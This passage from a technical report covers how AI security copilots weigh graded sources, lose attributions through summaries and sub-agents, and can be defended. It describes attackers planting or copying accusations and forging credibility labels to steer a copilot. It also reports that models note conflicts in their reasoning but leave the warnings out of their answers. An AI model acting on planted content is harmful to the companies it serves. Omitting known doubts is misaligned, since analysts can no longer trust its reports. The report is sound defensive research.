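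Reasoning models already handled direct conflicts well in 2025, and a current model with clear instructions may do better. But newer models that judged claims better than older ones did not weigh sources any better, and o3 failed completely when the bad source was the only one. A designer shouldn't assume, without testing, that the next model will fix this.

None of the four studies used Admiralty grades or security documents. Jia and colleagues attached credibility scores to threat reports in a small experiment, but five questions are too few to show how much the scores contributed. Admiralty grades are also harder for a model to use than a "Low" label, because it has to combine two marks that may conflict and understand that F means unknown rather than worst.

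A company can run its own test by collecting accusations that investigators have since settled and checking the three abilities separately:

- **Knowing.** Name a source without a grade, ask the model for a letter, and compare it with the letter that the company's analysts chose.
- **Reading.** Show two grades with no report attached and ask which is better, then ask what an F says about a source.
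- **Acting.** Attach a grade to an accusation and ask for the probability that it is true and for a decision on whether to block.

For the last of these, the tester can use the same method as for the TLP labels, changing the letter from A to E and keeping the digit and the text the same. Across the five digits, the average estimate from Samet's captains was 0.28 lower for E than for A. A model doesn't need to match that figure, but a model whose estimate falls by only 0.02 is hardly using the letter.

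The tester should run the same accusations in several arrangements, because the published results depend heavily on the arrangement. In one, the graded accusation is the only text about the address. In another, a better-graded source contradicts it. In a third, the accusation appears twice with the same source and grade, which should not change the model's estimate. The tester should also state the grade's meaning in words in some runs ("no record for this source") and give only the code in others.

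If the results show that the model handles words well and codes badly, the program can translate every grade into words before the model sees it. If the model reads both correctly but its estimates still hardly change, a clearer label is unlikely to help much, and the company will have to rely on training or on rules outside the model.

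## Whether a grade survives summaries, hand-offs and long reasoning

In the experiments so far, the model read each claim with its source beside it and answered immediately. In a long investigation, a copilot may base its verdict on a summary that another model wrote or on a note it saved last month. The grade can affect that verdict only if every rewrite keeps it. Even a grade that is kept may have little effect. In the label experiment by Yang and colleagues, a "Low" label right beside a search result only slightly reduced how often models adopted that result.

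### One blog post on its way to a verdict

Suppose a blog that appeared yesterday accuses 203.0.113.40, and an analyst grades the post F6. The table follows the accusation through an invented investigation.

| Point | What the next reader gets | What has gone | Closest experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting the post into passages | "203.0.113.40, attack server, active" | The blog's name, its age and its opening remark, "I haven't checked these" | None |
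| Summarising the passages | "Sources say that 203.0.113.40 is an attack server" | The fact that there is only one source | Summaries of coin tosses |
| Reporting to another agent | "203.0.113.40 is said to be an attack server" | Any mention of a source | False reports from sub-agents |
| Writing to memory | "203.0.113.40: attack server" | "Said to be" | Facts reworded as hearsay |
| Drafting the final report | "The payroll server contacted a known attack server" | Any sign of doubt | Missing warnings about false results |

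These losses can all happen without an attacker, though attackers can also remove grades on purpose. None of the experiments used a security copilot or an Admiralty grade, so applying their results to copilots is an inference.

Retrieval programs split long documents into short passages so that they can search them separately. If the grade belongs to the document and the program doesn't copy it to each passage, the grade is lost before a model reads the text. But copying the grade to every passage can make a claim look more reliable than it is. Suppose a government advisory reprints a list of accused addresses from forums and says the agency has found no evidence against any of them. A passage that contains only the list would inherit the agency's A grade without the statement that the accusations are unsupported.

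### When "someone said" disappears

Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, measured how much a phrase of attribution changes models' probability estimates. Models read a short description of a scene and estimated the probability of a statement about it. In separate calls, they read the same scene with one extra sentence, which people had written to make the statement more or less likely. In Jhang's illustration, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain until one hears about a water-splashing festival nearby. The extra sentence began with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that".

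The test covered 15 configurations, with two models tested twice under different settings. After "you learned", the estimates moved in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. "Someone said" reduced this movement by 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the 15 configurations. In the other two, Jhang couldn't establish a reduction.

| Model | Movement after "you learned" | Reduction after "someone said" | Share of movement lost |
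|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 19.4 points | 7.1 points | 37% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 28.9 | 8.9 | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.3 | 5.4 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 22.0 | 3.1 | 14% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 17.6 | 0.9 (not established) | 5% |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 18.7 | −0.6 (not established) | None |

Even in the 13 configurations with a clear effect, anonymous hearsay had 63% to 89% as much influence as a stated fact. Jhang had no human answers for comparison and doesn't claim to know how large the reduction should be. A small reduction may be reasonable for everyday scenes, since people seldom lie about such things, but an anonymous accusation against a server probably deserves a larger one.

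If a copilot behaves similarly, a summary that drops the attribution will raise the copilot's confidence in a claim by a few points, which could still change a decision. Its confidence in an accusation might rise from 0.66 to 0.71 without any new evidence and pass the company's 0.70 threshold for blocking.

Adding "someone said" to a claim can also move a model's estimate in the wrong direction. Jhang counts a reversal when a sentence that should raise the probability a model gives to a statement lowers it, or the other way round. Reversals became more common with "someone said" in all seven configurations for which Jhang reports them, rising from 7.9% to 12.5% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and from 16.3% to 22.1% for OLMo 2 7B. If the phrase only made models discount the claim, their estimates would move less but in the same direction, and a designer could correct for that. A copilot that made a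 reversal would rate 203.0.113.40 as less likely to be malicious because an unknown person had reported it as malicious.

Some of the extra reversals may be noise, because random variation can reverse a small movement more easily than a large one. Qwen3 8B, one of the smaller models, gave answers that differed by 9.6 points on average when Jhang asked it the same question twice.

For GPT-6.1 Sol, the phrase reduced the effect of weakening sentences from 24.7 to 16.5 points, but that of strengthening sentences only from 25.9 to 23.3. OLMo 2 showed the opposite pattern. Jhang noticed these patterns only after seeing the results and did not test them formally. If they hold for copilots, a model like GPT-6.1 Sol would be most affected when a summary drops the attribution from an innocent explanation. "A caller said the address belongs to the payroll supplier" would become "the address belongs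 to the payroll supplier", which is the kind of claim an attacker would most like to plant.

### What a summary does to the weight of evidence

A summary can preserve a conclusion but change how confident the next reader is in it. A 70% record is stronger evidence after 1,000 attributions than after 10. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models preserve this difference when a summary replaces the original record.

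They used coin tosses because the right answer is known exactly. A model saw either a written-out record of 64 tosses or a one-line summary of the numbers of heads and tails. It then saw 16 new tosses with a different proportion of heads and gave a new estimate. The researchers calculated how many new tosses the old evidence was worth:

w = m × a / S

Here m is the number of new tosses, a is how strongly the final estimate depends on the old proportion of heads, and S is how strongly it depends on the new one. An ideal reasoner gives the 64 old tosses four times as much weight as the 16 new ones, and w is 64 in both versions.

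Nine open-weight models gave the 64 tosses the weight of 20 to 53 tosses when they saw the record, and of 9 to 151 when they saw the summary. The largest model, with 397 billion parameters, came no closer to 64 than the smallest. After reading the summary, some models changed their estimates too little in response to new evidence and others too much. When asked how many heads to expect in the next hundred tosses, Qwen3.8-27B gave the record the weight of 38 tosses and the summary the weight of 151. For the largest model, the weights were 20 and 9. The weight also depended on how the question was worded. When Li and colleagues instead asked the largest model for the probability of heads on the next toss, it gave the summary the weight of 25 tosses.

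Suppose a copilot's memory contains the note "64 earlier connections to this address, 60 of them harmless". By analogy, one model might keep relying on the note after a run of clearly malicious connections, while another might disregard it after two or three, so no fixed correction would work for both. The researchers draw a similar lesson for memory summaries, but they gave their models all the evidence in the prompt and did not test external memory or retrieval.

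Reasoning before answering largely solved the problem. When three of the models reasoned first, they wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. The 64 tosses then counted as 58 to 67 tosses in either version. The answers followed the written total even when it was wrong. Qwen3.8-27B's answer did so in 179 of the 183 cases where a miscount would change it. Most miscounts came from the long records. After a summary, 94–99% of the answers matched the true counts, compared with 64–79% after a record. A summary that states its counts can therefore work better than the full record if the model calculates with them.

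Stronger models did better. Gemini 4 Argon, mostly without reasoning, valued the 64 tosses at 58 to 64. Claude Opus 5.5, whose reasoning users can't switch off, valued them at 66. GPT-6 Sol, with reasoning off, valued the record at 67 to 72 but the summary at 39 to 49. Coin tosses are also about the easiest evidence to summarise, because a single count captures everything relevant, whereas a threat report has no such count.

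### Sources described as 95% or 55% accurate

One part of the same study comes close to testing a reliability letter. Instead of tosses, the model read that a source reports a certain probability of heads, and that checks had found the source's past reports accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. If a source is right with probability r and otherwise tells the reader nothing, the best estimate is:

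estimate = r × s + (1 − r) / 2

Here s is the probability that the source reports. If s is 25%, a reader should estimate 26% when the source is 95% accurate and 36% when it is 55% accurate. If s changes, the estimate should move by 0.95 of the change for the more accurate source and by 0.55 of the change for the less accurate one. The reader should also abandon the less accurate source's number sooner when new tosses contradict it.

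| Model | Share followed, 95% source | Share followed, 55% source | Share kept after 16 tosses, 95% source | Share kept after 16 tosses, 55% source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.45 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.88 | 0.74 | About 0.3 | About 0.3 |

Of the six models in this test, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source at the start and dropped its number as the evidence came in, but its initial discount was much too small. Gemma 3 27B fully trusted a source that was right barely more than half the time. Llama 3.1 8B neither discounted the weaker source nor dropped its number.

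Reasoning helped less with an accuracy figure than with the counts, because the models disagreed about how to use the figure. Qwen3.8-27B ignored the source and answered from the new tosses alone in 54% of its reasoning traces. Qwen3-32B most often calculated the probability that the source was right, while Qwen3.5-122B most often mixed the source's number with the tosses in proportion to the stated accuracy. A "usually reliable" note is vaguer than "accurate 95% of the time", so a copilot may well handle it even less consistently.

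### False reports from a sub-agent

In large investigations, the main model often passes a document to a sub-agent, a second language model, which reads it and returns a report. The main model sees only the report, so it misses any caveat that the sub-agent left out.

Yang and colleagues tested this with research papers and nineteenth-century novels. The main model had to summarise three named documents, and for each it could ask a sub-agent for a five-sentence summary. The researchers had replaced one main claim in that summary with a false one. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, said the Transformer relied on convolution instead of attention. On average, the 14 models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time. They repeated it 26.8% of the time even for documents they had summarised correctly without help. They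 were also more likely to repeat false claims about papers published after their training ended, which is worrying for a copilot, whose work is mostly about recent events.

The models adopted the sub-agent's false claim far more often when they had to answer questions about a long document than when they summarized. They adopted it 94.7% of the time overall when answering questions, and 91.9% of the time when they could answer correctly without it. This is probably because a model can leave a doubtful detail out of a summary but has to address it when asked about it.

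Telling the model where the text came from would probably not help much. In one comparison, six models adopted a false summary 39.0% of the time when it came from a sub-agent, 36.7% when the user supplied it and 37.4% when it appeared under a heading for retrieved context.

These results cover only false claims, and a missing grade is probably harder to catch. A model that knows the Transformer paper can recognise a false sentence about it, but if a true sentence loses the words "according to one blog", what remains doesn't contradict anything the model knows.

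### Doubts that stay in the reasoning

A grade can still be lost in the final report, sometimes after the model has detected the problem. Yang and colleagues found that when models had adopted a false result from a web search or a code-running tool, only 4.2% of their final answers included a warning to the user. Muse Glimmer 30B produced many of those warnings, and without that model the figure was 1.5%. These figures exclude the sub-agent tests.

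The models often expressed doubts in their reasoning that they left out of their answers. The researchers could read the full reasoning of two Qwen models. When these models adopted a false number from the code tool, they had first mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and written down the correct number in 73% and 64%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite noted a conflict in 62.8% of its available reasoning summaries for web search, but none of the answers that followed included a warning. The rates for two GPT models were 4–15%, but their maker releases only summaries of their reasoning, which may omit doubts.

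The tasks called for short answers, which left little room for caveats, so a copilot writing a full report might include them more often. Still, an analyst shouldn't take a verdict without caveats as a sign that the model found nothing wrong.

Hedged evidence can also change a model's answer without the model passing the hedge on to the reader. Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, gave older models explanations that reached the correct answer by guesswork or vague memory. On science questions, GPT-3.5's accuracy rose from 67% with no evidence to 85%, so it relied on the guesses, yet its stated confidence stayed at about 0.84. The guesses in this test were always correct, which would not be true of guesses supplied by an attacker.

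### No better than the weakest necessary premise

**A conclusion should get no better grade than its weakest necessary premise.** A premise is necessary if the conclusion would lose its support without it. This rule can keep weak evidence visible through any number of steps. It is a proposal based on probability, and its effect in a working copilot is untested.

The reasoning behind it is short. If a conclusion depends on several premises, all of them have to be true, and the probability of that can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one:

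P(all premises true) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, …, pₙ)

In the payroll case, suppose the vendor has now explained how it knows about the address. The probabilities are the averages from Samet's captains.

| Step | New premise | Grade | Conclusion so far | Best possible grade | Probability if the premises are independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Two separate logs show that the payroll server sent data to 203.0.113.40 on Tuesday | A1 (0.96) | The server sent data to this address | A1 | 0.96 |
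| 2 | The vendor's researchers found attack software on that machine in March | B2 (0.81) | The server sent data to a machine that attackers used in March | B2 | 0.78 |
| 3 | A partner's feed lists the attackers as still active there | C3 (0.60) | The server sent data to attackers | C3 | 0.47 |

The final conclusion gets a C3 at best, however good the logs are. Strictly, Admiralty grades apply only to individual reports, so "C3" here describes the most support the evidence can give the conclusion.

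The actual probability is usually below the ceiling. It is 0.47 if the premises are independent, and it falls to 1 − (0.04 + 0.19 + 0.40) = 0.37 if their errors never coincide. It reaches 0.60 only if the errors overlap as much as possible. A long chain of B2 premises can therefore end in a conclusion that is probably false, even though the rule allows it a B2. For long chains, a program should report the number of necessary premises along with the worst grade.

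None of these figures reaches 0.70, so the copilot should alert an analyst instead of proposing a block. The table also shows that more logs can't raise the ceiling, though asking the hosting provider who uses the machine now might.

When one premise has the worse letter and another has the worse digit, a cautious program can take the worse of each, so premises graded B4 and D3 limit the conclusion to D4 at best. F and 6 need separate treatment because they mean that the source or the claim could not be judged. A conclusion that depends on such a premise cannot be judged either, unless another premise it needs is already improbable.

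Each hand-off also adds the premise that the summary matches the original. If a sub-agent read the vendor's report, the second step depends on that premise too. Yang and colleagues measured how often models pass on a false summary, not how often sub-agents write one, so a company would have to check a sample of its own summaries.

### When the rule is too strict

A weak premise stops being necessary when there is another way to reach the conclusion. Suppose police records, graded A1, show that the attackers logged in to the machine on Tuesday. The conclusion then needs only the logs and the police records, and the partner's C3 no longer matters. A program can find the weakest premise in each line of argument and keep the best result:

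ceiling = best over all lines of argument (weakest premise in each)

This version is still too strict when several weak arguments have independent origins, because together they support the conclusion better than any one of them does.

The rule can also lower a claim's grade because someone disreputable made it first. When investigators confirm a forum user's accusation, the accusation is graded E1, and taking the worst letter would give every conclusion based on it an E. The program should use the investigators' report as the premise instead. A more modest conclusion may not need the weak premise. For example, "Someone should find out who uses this machine" follows from the first two steps, even if the partner's feed is wrong.

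A program would make its worst mistake by treating everything in the model's input as a necessary premise. That rule is right for sharing limits, but applied to grades, it would let one F6 blog among forty documents give every verdict an F6, and analysts would soon ignore the grades. Asking the model to list its premises takes little compute, but the model may leave out the weak ones. A better test is to remove a passage and run the case again. If the verdict and its probability hardly change, the passage wasn't necessary. Each passage needs several repeats because models vary from run to run. That is probably practical for a proposed block on a payroll server, but not for tens of thousands of alerts a day.

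## Making models and retrieval systems respect the grades

Models tend to give too little weight to the grade beside a passage, and a summary can leave the grade out. Designers can address this at five points, from the search that picks the passages to the program that carries out the model's requests.

| Where the grade acts | What the designer changes | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Before the model | Which passages the search passes on, and in what order | The search program |
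| In the prompt | Labels beside the passages and instructions for using them | The prompt |
| In training | The model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) | The weights or the provider's training service, plus training examples |
| Inside the network | How strongly the model draws on each passage as it answers | The weights and the code that runs the model |
| After the model | Which of the model's requests take effect | The tools that the model calls |

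A company that rents a closed model can usually control only the first two and the last.

### Before the model: deleting and re-ranking

The bluntest method is to delete passages from badly graded sources. Text that never reaches the model can't mislead it, however persuasive it is. A milder method keeps every passage in the running but adds credibility to the relevance score that the search already uses:

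ranking score = relevance + β × credibility

The designer chooses β, and the model gets the passages with the highest totals.

In *Resolving Conflicting Evidence in Automated Fact-Checking*, Ge, Wu and colleagues compared both methods with a third, which describes each source in words beside its passage. To build their 2025 dataset, CONFACT, they took 3,180 claims that fact-checkers had already settled, turned each into a yes-or-no question and collected the first ten Google results. GPT-4 found pages on both sides for 611 claims, and human annotators confirmed the conflict for 287 of them. The source ratings came from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news outlets. It doesn't cover every site, so the researchers also made a fuller set in which a language model wrote the missing ratings.

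The scores below are F1 values out of 100, averaged over the "yes" and "no" questions. Accuracy would be misleading because the right answer was "no" for 486 of the 611 questions, so a program that always answered "no" would be right 79.5% of the time. Without any ratings, Llama 3.1 scored 66.1 and Mistral 70.8.

| Use of the ratings | Llama 3.1, expert ratings | Llama 3.1, fuller set | Mistral, expert ratings | Mistral, fuller set |
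|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete low-rated sources | 66.3 | 62.3 | 71.0 | 68.6 |
| Re-rank | 62.8 | 65.0 | 67.8 | 70.0 |
| Describe the source beside the passage | 68.0 | 69.3 | 73.1 | 73.5 |

Deleting sources by expert ratings changed almost nothing, probably because many sites had no rating and stayed in. With the fuller set of ratings, the program could delete more, and both models did worse. But the same imperfect ratings helped when the models could read them as text. A convincing passage can still outweigh a mistaken description, as long as the passage hasn't been deleted. Re-ranking lowered every score, and Ge and colleagues explain that a credible source doesn't always have the most relevant passage. They also warn that deletion can remove counter-evidence.

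The differences are only a few points, so some may be due to chance, and the models date from 2024. Qwen 2, the third model in the test, gained least from the descriptions. The researchers attribute this to its weaker handling of long inputs. The project's human annotators also made grading mistakes, classing as trustworthy 69.8% of the misleading sources that Media Bias/Fact Check had flagged as unreliable.

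### In the prompt: compare, verify or disclose

Besides labels, Yang and colleagues tried three instructions that don't require them. They told the model to check a tool's result against its own knowledge and the constraints of the task (COMPARE), to investigate conflicting results with more tool calls (VERIFY), or to report conflicts and explain the basis for its answer (DISCLOSE).

In each cell below, the first figure is how often six models adopted a false result, and the second is how often they answered correctly when the result was true.

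| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% / 94.2% | 39.0% / 68.1% | 40.2% / 99.8% |
| COMPARE | 67.6% / 90.9% | 29.3% / 63.7% | 31.2% / 100.0% |
| VERIFY | 70.0% / 94.2% | 35.2% / 69.9% | 30.4% / 99.9% |
| DISCLOSE | 72.0% / 93.3% | 38.0% / 66.4% | 38.6% / 99.9% |

COMPARE worked best against false search results, preventing 7.8 adoptions per 100, but it also made the models discount true results, which led to 3.3 fewer correct answers per 100. If adopting a false result is as bad as losing a correct answer, COMPARE is worth using in search only when about 30% or more of the results are false. VERIFY prevented fewer adoptions in search but didn't reduce accuracy, so it is the better default.

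VERIFY also suits a copilot better, because a model with no information about 203.0.113.40 can still look for the payroll supplier's contract or try to find out who rents the machine. More searching helps only if it finds new evidence, and a second search of the open web may return only another copy of the accusation.

The figures somewhat understate the value of DISCLOSE, because a model that repeats a false result but warns the reader about it still counts as having adopted it. A security analyst would find that warning useful.

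The way a result reaches the model can matter more than any of these instructions. The models adopted the code tool's false numbers 40.2% of the time when they ran the tool themselves, but only 1.8% of the time when the user supplied the same numbers. For search, the difference was smaller and reversed, with an adoption rate of 75.4% for results from the tool and 82.7% for the same text under a heading for retrieved context. These set-ups also differed in which tools the model could use, so the format may not explain the whole gap. A designer who moves graded passages to a new part of the prompt should repeat the tests.

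A wrong label in the prompt does limited harm, because the models give labels so little weight.

### In training: teaching a model to use labels

Training can make a model more responsive to labels. The starting point is credibility-aware generation, which Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) taught to Llama 2 and Mistral models in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They took a set of ordinary questions with accompanying passages and put a label of "high", "medium" or "low" credibility before each passage. They then gave GPT-3.5 each question with its labelled passages and correct answer, and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels. They trained the Llama 2 and Mistral models on these explanations.

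One test used 480 multiple-choice questions about the news, each with four options, and three false articles for every genuine one. Random guessing would score 25%.

| Model | Labels in the prompt, no special training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 21.3% | 44.2% |
| Mistral 7B | 31.5% | 61.3% |

The training examples labelled passages only by their relevance to the question, so what the models learned carried over to labels about sources. Some of the gain may come from the written explanations rather than the labels. A comparison model trained on similar questions without explanations or labels scored 38.3% when given the labels.

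The method depends heavily on correct labels. In most of the tests, a search program assigned them from its own relevance scores. When Pan and colleagues instead marked exactly the passages that supported the answer as "high", the trained Llama 2 7B rose from 34.0% to 62.6% on a set of multi-step questions. Its average gain over three datasets was 14.4 points. They didn't test deliberately false labels, but a model trained to follow labels will presumably follow a forged "high" more readily too.

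Their way of choosing labels would also cause trouble in a copilot. It scores an article's relevance, lowers the score if the article is old, and then takes the lower of that score and the source's reliability. A reliable source on the wrong subject therefore gets the same "low" label as an unreliable source on the right one. A company should train the model on source reliability alone and let the search program handle relevance.

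Finer scores, from 0 to 9, did worse than the three levels in 12 of 16 comparisons, all with models that had no special training. This is a reason to test whether a model can use all the Admiralty grades before putting them in a prompt.

#### Training against repetition

Schuster and colleagues aimed at a narrower fault, the models' tendency to follow repeated text over a better source. Their method uses two copies of Gemma 3 4B. One copy, the teacher, stays as it was. The other, the student, trains to minimise this quantity:

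loss = 0.2 × KL(teacher on U, student on U) + 0.8 × KL(teacher on U, student on R)

U is a prompt that shows two conflicting tables once each, and R is the same prompt with one table repeated. KL measures how much two sets of answer probabilities differ. The first term keeps the student close to its original preferences among sources. The second trains it to answer R as the teacher answered U.

The researchers trained the student on newspapers and private individuals and tested it on governments and social media accounts. They also prompted it to consider the credibility of sources, so the results reflect both the training and the prompt. When an unattributed table competed with a government's, repeating the unattributed table moved the original model by 45.9 points and the student by 9.55, a reduction of 79.2%. The student kept 72.5% of the original model's preference for the government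 over no source. When a social media account competed with the government, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the government grew from 3.4 to 9.1.

This is the most promising training result for source grading, but it comes from one small model, identical tables and a forced choice between two answers. The researchers acknowledge that a program that deleted duplicates would have worked in their setup. Training could be more useful where copies differ in wording, but the researchers haven't tested that.

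The student model also learns the teacher's ranking of sources, including its mistakes. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that this ranking is right. They note that interest groups can capture institutions, and that an individual from a marginalised group can be more credible than the official view.

#### Standard methods without labels

Yang and colleagues tried to train models to resist false search results in general. One method used examples of successful answers, including some given despite a false result. Another, direct preference optimisation (DPO), used pairs of responses to train the model to prefer the one that resisted the false result. A third, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), rewarded correct answers whether the search results were true or false. The table cells again show how often models adopted false results and how accurate they were with true ones.

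| Training | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Gemma 4 31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.1% / 92.8% | 68.8% / 94.5% | 67.2% / 95.5% |
| Examples, including resistance | 78.6% / 90.7% | 78.6% / 85.6% | 71.6% / 91.9% |
| DPO | 78.4% / 91.1% | 67.4% / 93.8% | 66.1% / 95.2% |
| GRPO | 80.6% / 92.1% | 71.3% / 94.7% | 68.1% / 95.5% |

Only DPO reduced adoption of false results in all three models, and by no more than 4.7 points. Training on examples increased adoption in two of the models. These results look much worse than those for credibility-aware generation, but here the models had to recognise a false result from its content, and nothing in the content of a plausible falsehood shows that it is false. A credibility label supplies the missing information, so a company that trains its own model should include labels in the examples.

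### Inside the network: turning down attention

As a model writes each token, components called attention heads determine how strongly it draws on every earlier token. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CrAM*, reduce that attention for passages with low credibility scores. In selected heads, they multiply the attention to each passage by a factor that depends on its score s:

factor = (s − lowest score) / (highest score − lowest score)

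They then rescale the head's attention so that it still adds up to one.

The method chooses heads by taking 100 questions with a known false passage, suppressing that passage in one head at a time, and recording how far the probability of the false answer drops. The heads with the largest drops have the most influence on that answer. Another 100 questions are used to decide how many heads to change. Selecting heads matters because changing every head in Llama 3 8B cut its score on a set of trivia questions from 64.4% to 51.5%.

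In the main test, each model received four Wikipedia passages and one false article. The figures are the share of trivia answers that exactly matched the correct answer.

| Set-up | Qwen1.5 7B | Llama 2 13B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four genuine passages only | 55.3% | 62.5% | 64.3% |
| False article added | 25.0% | 28.0% | 36.8% |
| Perfect scores in the prompt | 27.4% | 23.1% | 53.5% |
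| CrAM with perfect scores | 52.9% | 59.9% | 64.4% |
| Deletion, scores from GPT-3.5 | 49.5% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| CrAM, scores from GPT-3.5 | 52.1% | 56.2% | 62.2% |

With perfect scores, CrAM undid nearly all the damage, while writing the same scores in the prompt helped two of the three models only a little. With realistic scores, CrAM was only 1.8 to 4.5 points better than deleting low-scoring passages.

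The formula explains why CrAM and deletion give such similar results. The passage with the lowest score always gets a factor of zero in the selected heads, even if its score is good. If a search returned two passages graded A and one graded B, the B passage would get no weight in those heads. When a search returns a single passage, the highest and lowest scores are equal and the formula divides by zero. A copilot that finds only one post about an address, graded F6, would need a different rule, such as a fixed factor for each letter.

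#### Credibility without grades

Adila, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *CrEst*, do without grades and estimate credibility from how well the passages agree. A program turns each passage into a list of numbers, as in retrieval, and measures the squared distance δ between every pair. It then imagines an unseen true document and estimates how far passage i is from it by using two others, j and k:

distance of i from the truth = ½ (δᵢⱼ + δᵢₖ − δⱼₖ)

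credibility of i = 1 / distance of i from the truth

One version uses these scores to adjust attention, which requires access to the model's weights. Another, which works on closed models, prompts the model several times, each time with scores from a different embedding program (the software that makes the lists of numbers), and keeps the answer closest to the others. This second version raised Mistral 7B's score from 59.7% to 64.3% on one set of questions and from 43.0% to 50.0% on another. Gemma 7B's score rose from 42.7% to 73.8% on the first set but fell from 26.6% to 22.6% on the second.

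Copied accusations would defeat this method. Suppose two blogs carry nearly the same paragraph accusing 203.0.113.40, so the squared distance between them is 0.1. The payroll supplier's contract, which lists the address as a backup server, is at a squared distance of 1.0 from each blog. The method then estimates each blog's squared distance from the truth as ½ (0.1 + 1.0 − 1.0) = 0.05, and the contract's as ½ (1.0 + 1.0 − 0.1) = 0.95. Each blog gets 19 times the contract's credibility. The formula works only if the passages' errors are independent, and copied passages share the same errors.

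Adila and colleagues acknowledge that the method can fail when more than half the passages are unreliable, which they consider rare in practice. This is probably more common with a new threat, because few genuine documents exist to outnumber the planted ones, so a copilot shouldn't use agreement among texts in place of grades.

#### Signals that a result is false

Yang and colleagues found that a simple classifier could use a model's internal activity after a code tool returned a result to tell almost perfectly whether the result was true. It scored at least 0.993 in all three models they examined, where guessing gives 0.5. To make the models more suspicious, they then pushed this activity in the direction associated with false results. The models generally adopted the tool's results less often, but their accuracy improved little, and the strongest push made all three less accurate even with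 true results. A model can often do the sums itself, so a false number may conflict with something it has already worked out, but it has no comparable check for an unknown address.

### After the model: a check in code

The methods so far all try to change what the model concludes. A check in ordinary program code leaves the conclusion alone and restricts what happens next. For this to work, the model must have no direct access to the firewall. It can only submit a request that names an action, an address and the passages that support the action. The program then takes these steps:

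1. It looks up the grade of each cited passage in the company's own database and ignores any grade that the model has written.
2. It discards passages that don't contain an accusation against the address.
3. It finds the highest permission that any remaining passage has under the tier table.
4. It carries out the request if the permission covers it. If not, it takes the strongest step that the permission allows.

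If the copilot tries to draft a block on 203.0.113.40 and cites only the vendor's appendix (C) and two blogs (F), the program opens a case for an analyst instead. It would do so even if one of the blogs had made the model completely certain. The check doesn't need access to the model's weights, and it keeps working when the provider replaces the model.

The check's error rate in practice is unknown, since even the CG-CTI team did not test its rules on a working firewall. A company can test its own check by running it on past cases whose outcome is known, counting the wrong blocks it stops and the right blocks it delays, and measuring how long each delay lasts.

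The check enforces the grades as they stand, so an attacker who has earned a B can still get a block drafted. The second step is also difficult. A model that relies on a blog's accusation against an address may cite a government advisory that mentions the address only to say that the agency has no evidence against it. A search for the address would accept that citation. Deciding whether the advisory makes the accusation requires judgment, and if another language model does this, the check is no longer purely code.

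An analyst who approves blocks will also read the model's explanation, which the check doesn't cover. So the approval screen should show the program's list of sources and grades above the model's text.

Closing an alert needs the same control. The model might close a case because of an outside text but cite only the company's logs. To catch this, the program can rerun the case without the outside texts or the log fields that outsiders fill, and close the alert only if the verdict stays the same. The second run roughly doubles the computation for each alert that the copilot proposes to close.

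### Early warnings from unknown sources

The main objection to strict tiers is that they suppress true warnings. The first person to report a new attack may be a researcher with a day-old blog. That post gets an F6, and the tier table allows the copilot only to mention it. A second report may take a long time to appear, since even commercial vendors' reports overlap very little.

Some of the evidence above supports the objection. In CONFACT, deleting sources with the help of model-written ratings made both models worse. Pan and colleagues argue for keeping low-rated documents because filtering by imprecise ratings can remove useful ones. These experiments used general questions, so they don't show how often a company would miss a real attack by deleting low-rated sources.

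One reply is that a warning too weak to justify a block can still justify a look. Let p be the probability that the accusation is true, H the harm that acting on a true accusation prevents, W the harm of a wrong block, and c the cost of a check that would settle the matter. Then:

block if p × H > (1 − p) × W

check if p × H > c

Suppose 3% of accusations from unknown blogs are true, catching an attack saves 200 hours of work, a wrong block wastes 40 hours, and a check takes 15 minutes. Acting on an accusation would then save an average of 6 hours. Wrong blocks would waste an average of 38.8 hours per accusation, so the copilot shouldn't propose a block. A check takes far less time than it would save, so the copilot should search the company's logs for the accused address and tell an analyst if it finds a connection. The company would have to add this to the tier table as an explicit exception.

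Attackers could abuse the exception by publishing accusations against hundreds of addresses that most companies contact every day. Each accusation would produce a match in the logs and a case for an analyst. A daily limit on these cases would cap the workload, but a genuine warning might then wait in the queue. Even without such an attack, salary records can leak while someone makes the check.

The reply doesn't help if the search program has already deleted the post, because nobody will see the warning and check it. The program should therefore delete only posts from sources the company has judged bad (grade E), not from unknown ones (grade F). It can also reserve a place or two in its results for sources graded F. It should still keep the list short, since Ge and colleagues found that giving models ten passages instead of five did not improve their answers.

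A company can measure whether its tiers are too strict by recording every request that the check reduced because the only support came from an F source, then looking up three months later how many of those accusations proved true. Under the blocking rule and the costs above, waiting and blocking lose the same amount when about 17% prove true. A share of 3% would therefore justify the limit, but if the share is above 17%, the company is losing more by waiting than it would by blocking.

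## Corroboration rules for claims from weak sources

The tier table limits what a copilot may do based on a single source. Accusations against 203.0.113.40 from five weak sources might justify a stronger action than one accusation would, but only if they rest on more than one piece of evidence. A company therefore needs a way to count pieces of evidence rather than publishers, and a rule for how much evidence each action requires.

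### Tracing reports to their origin

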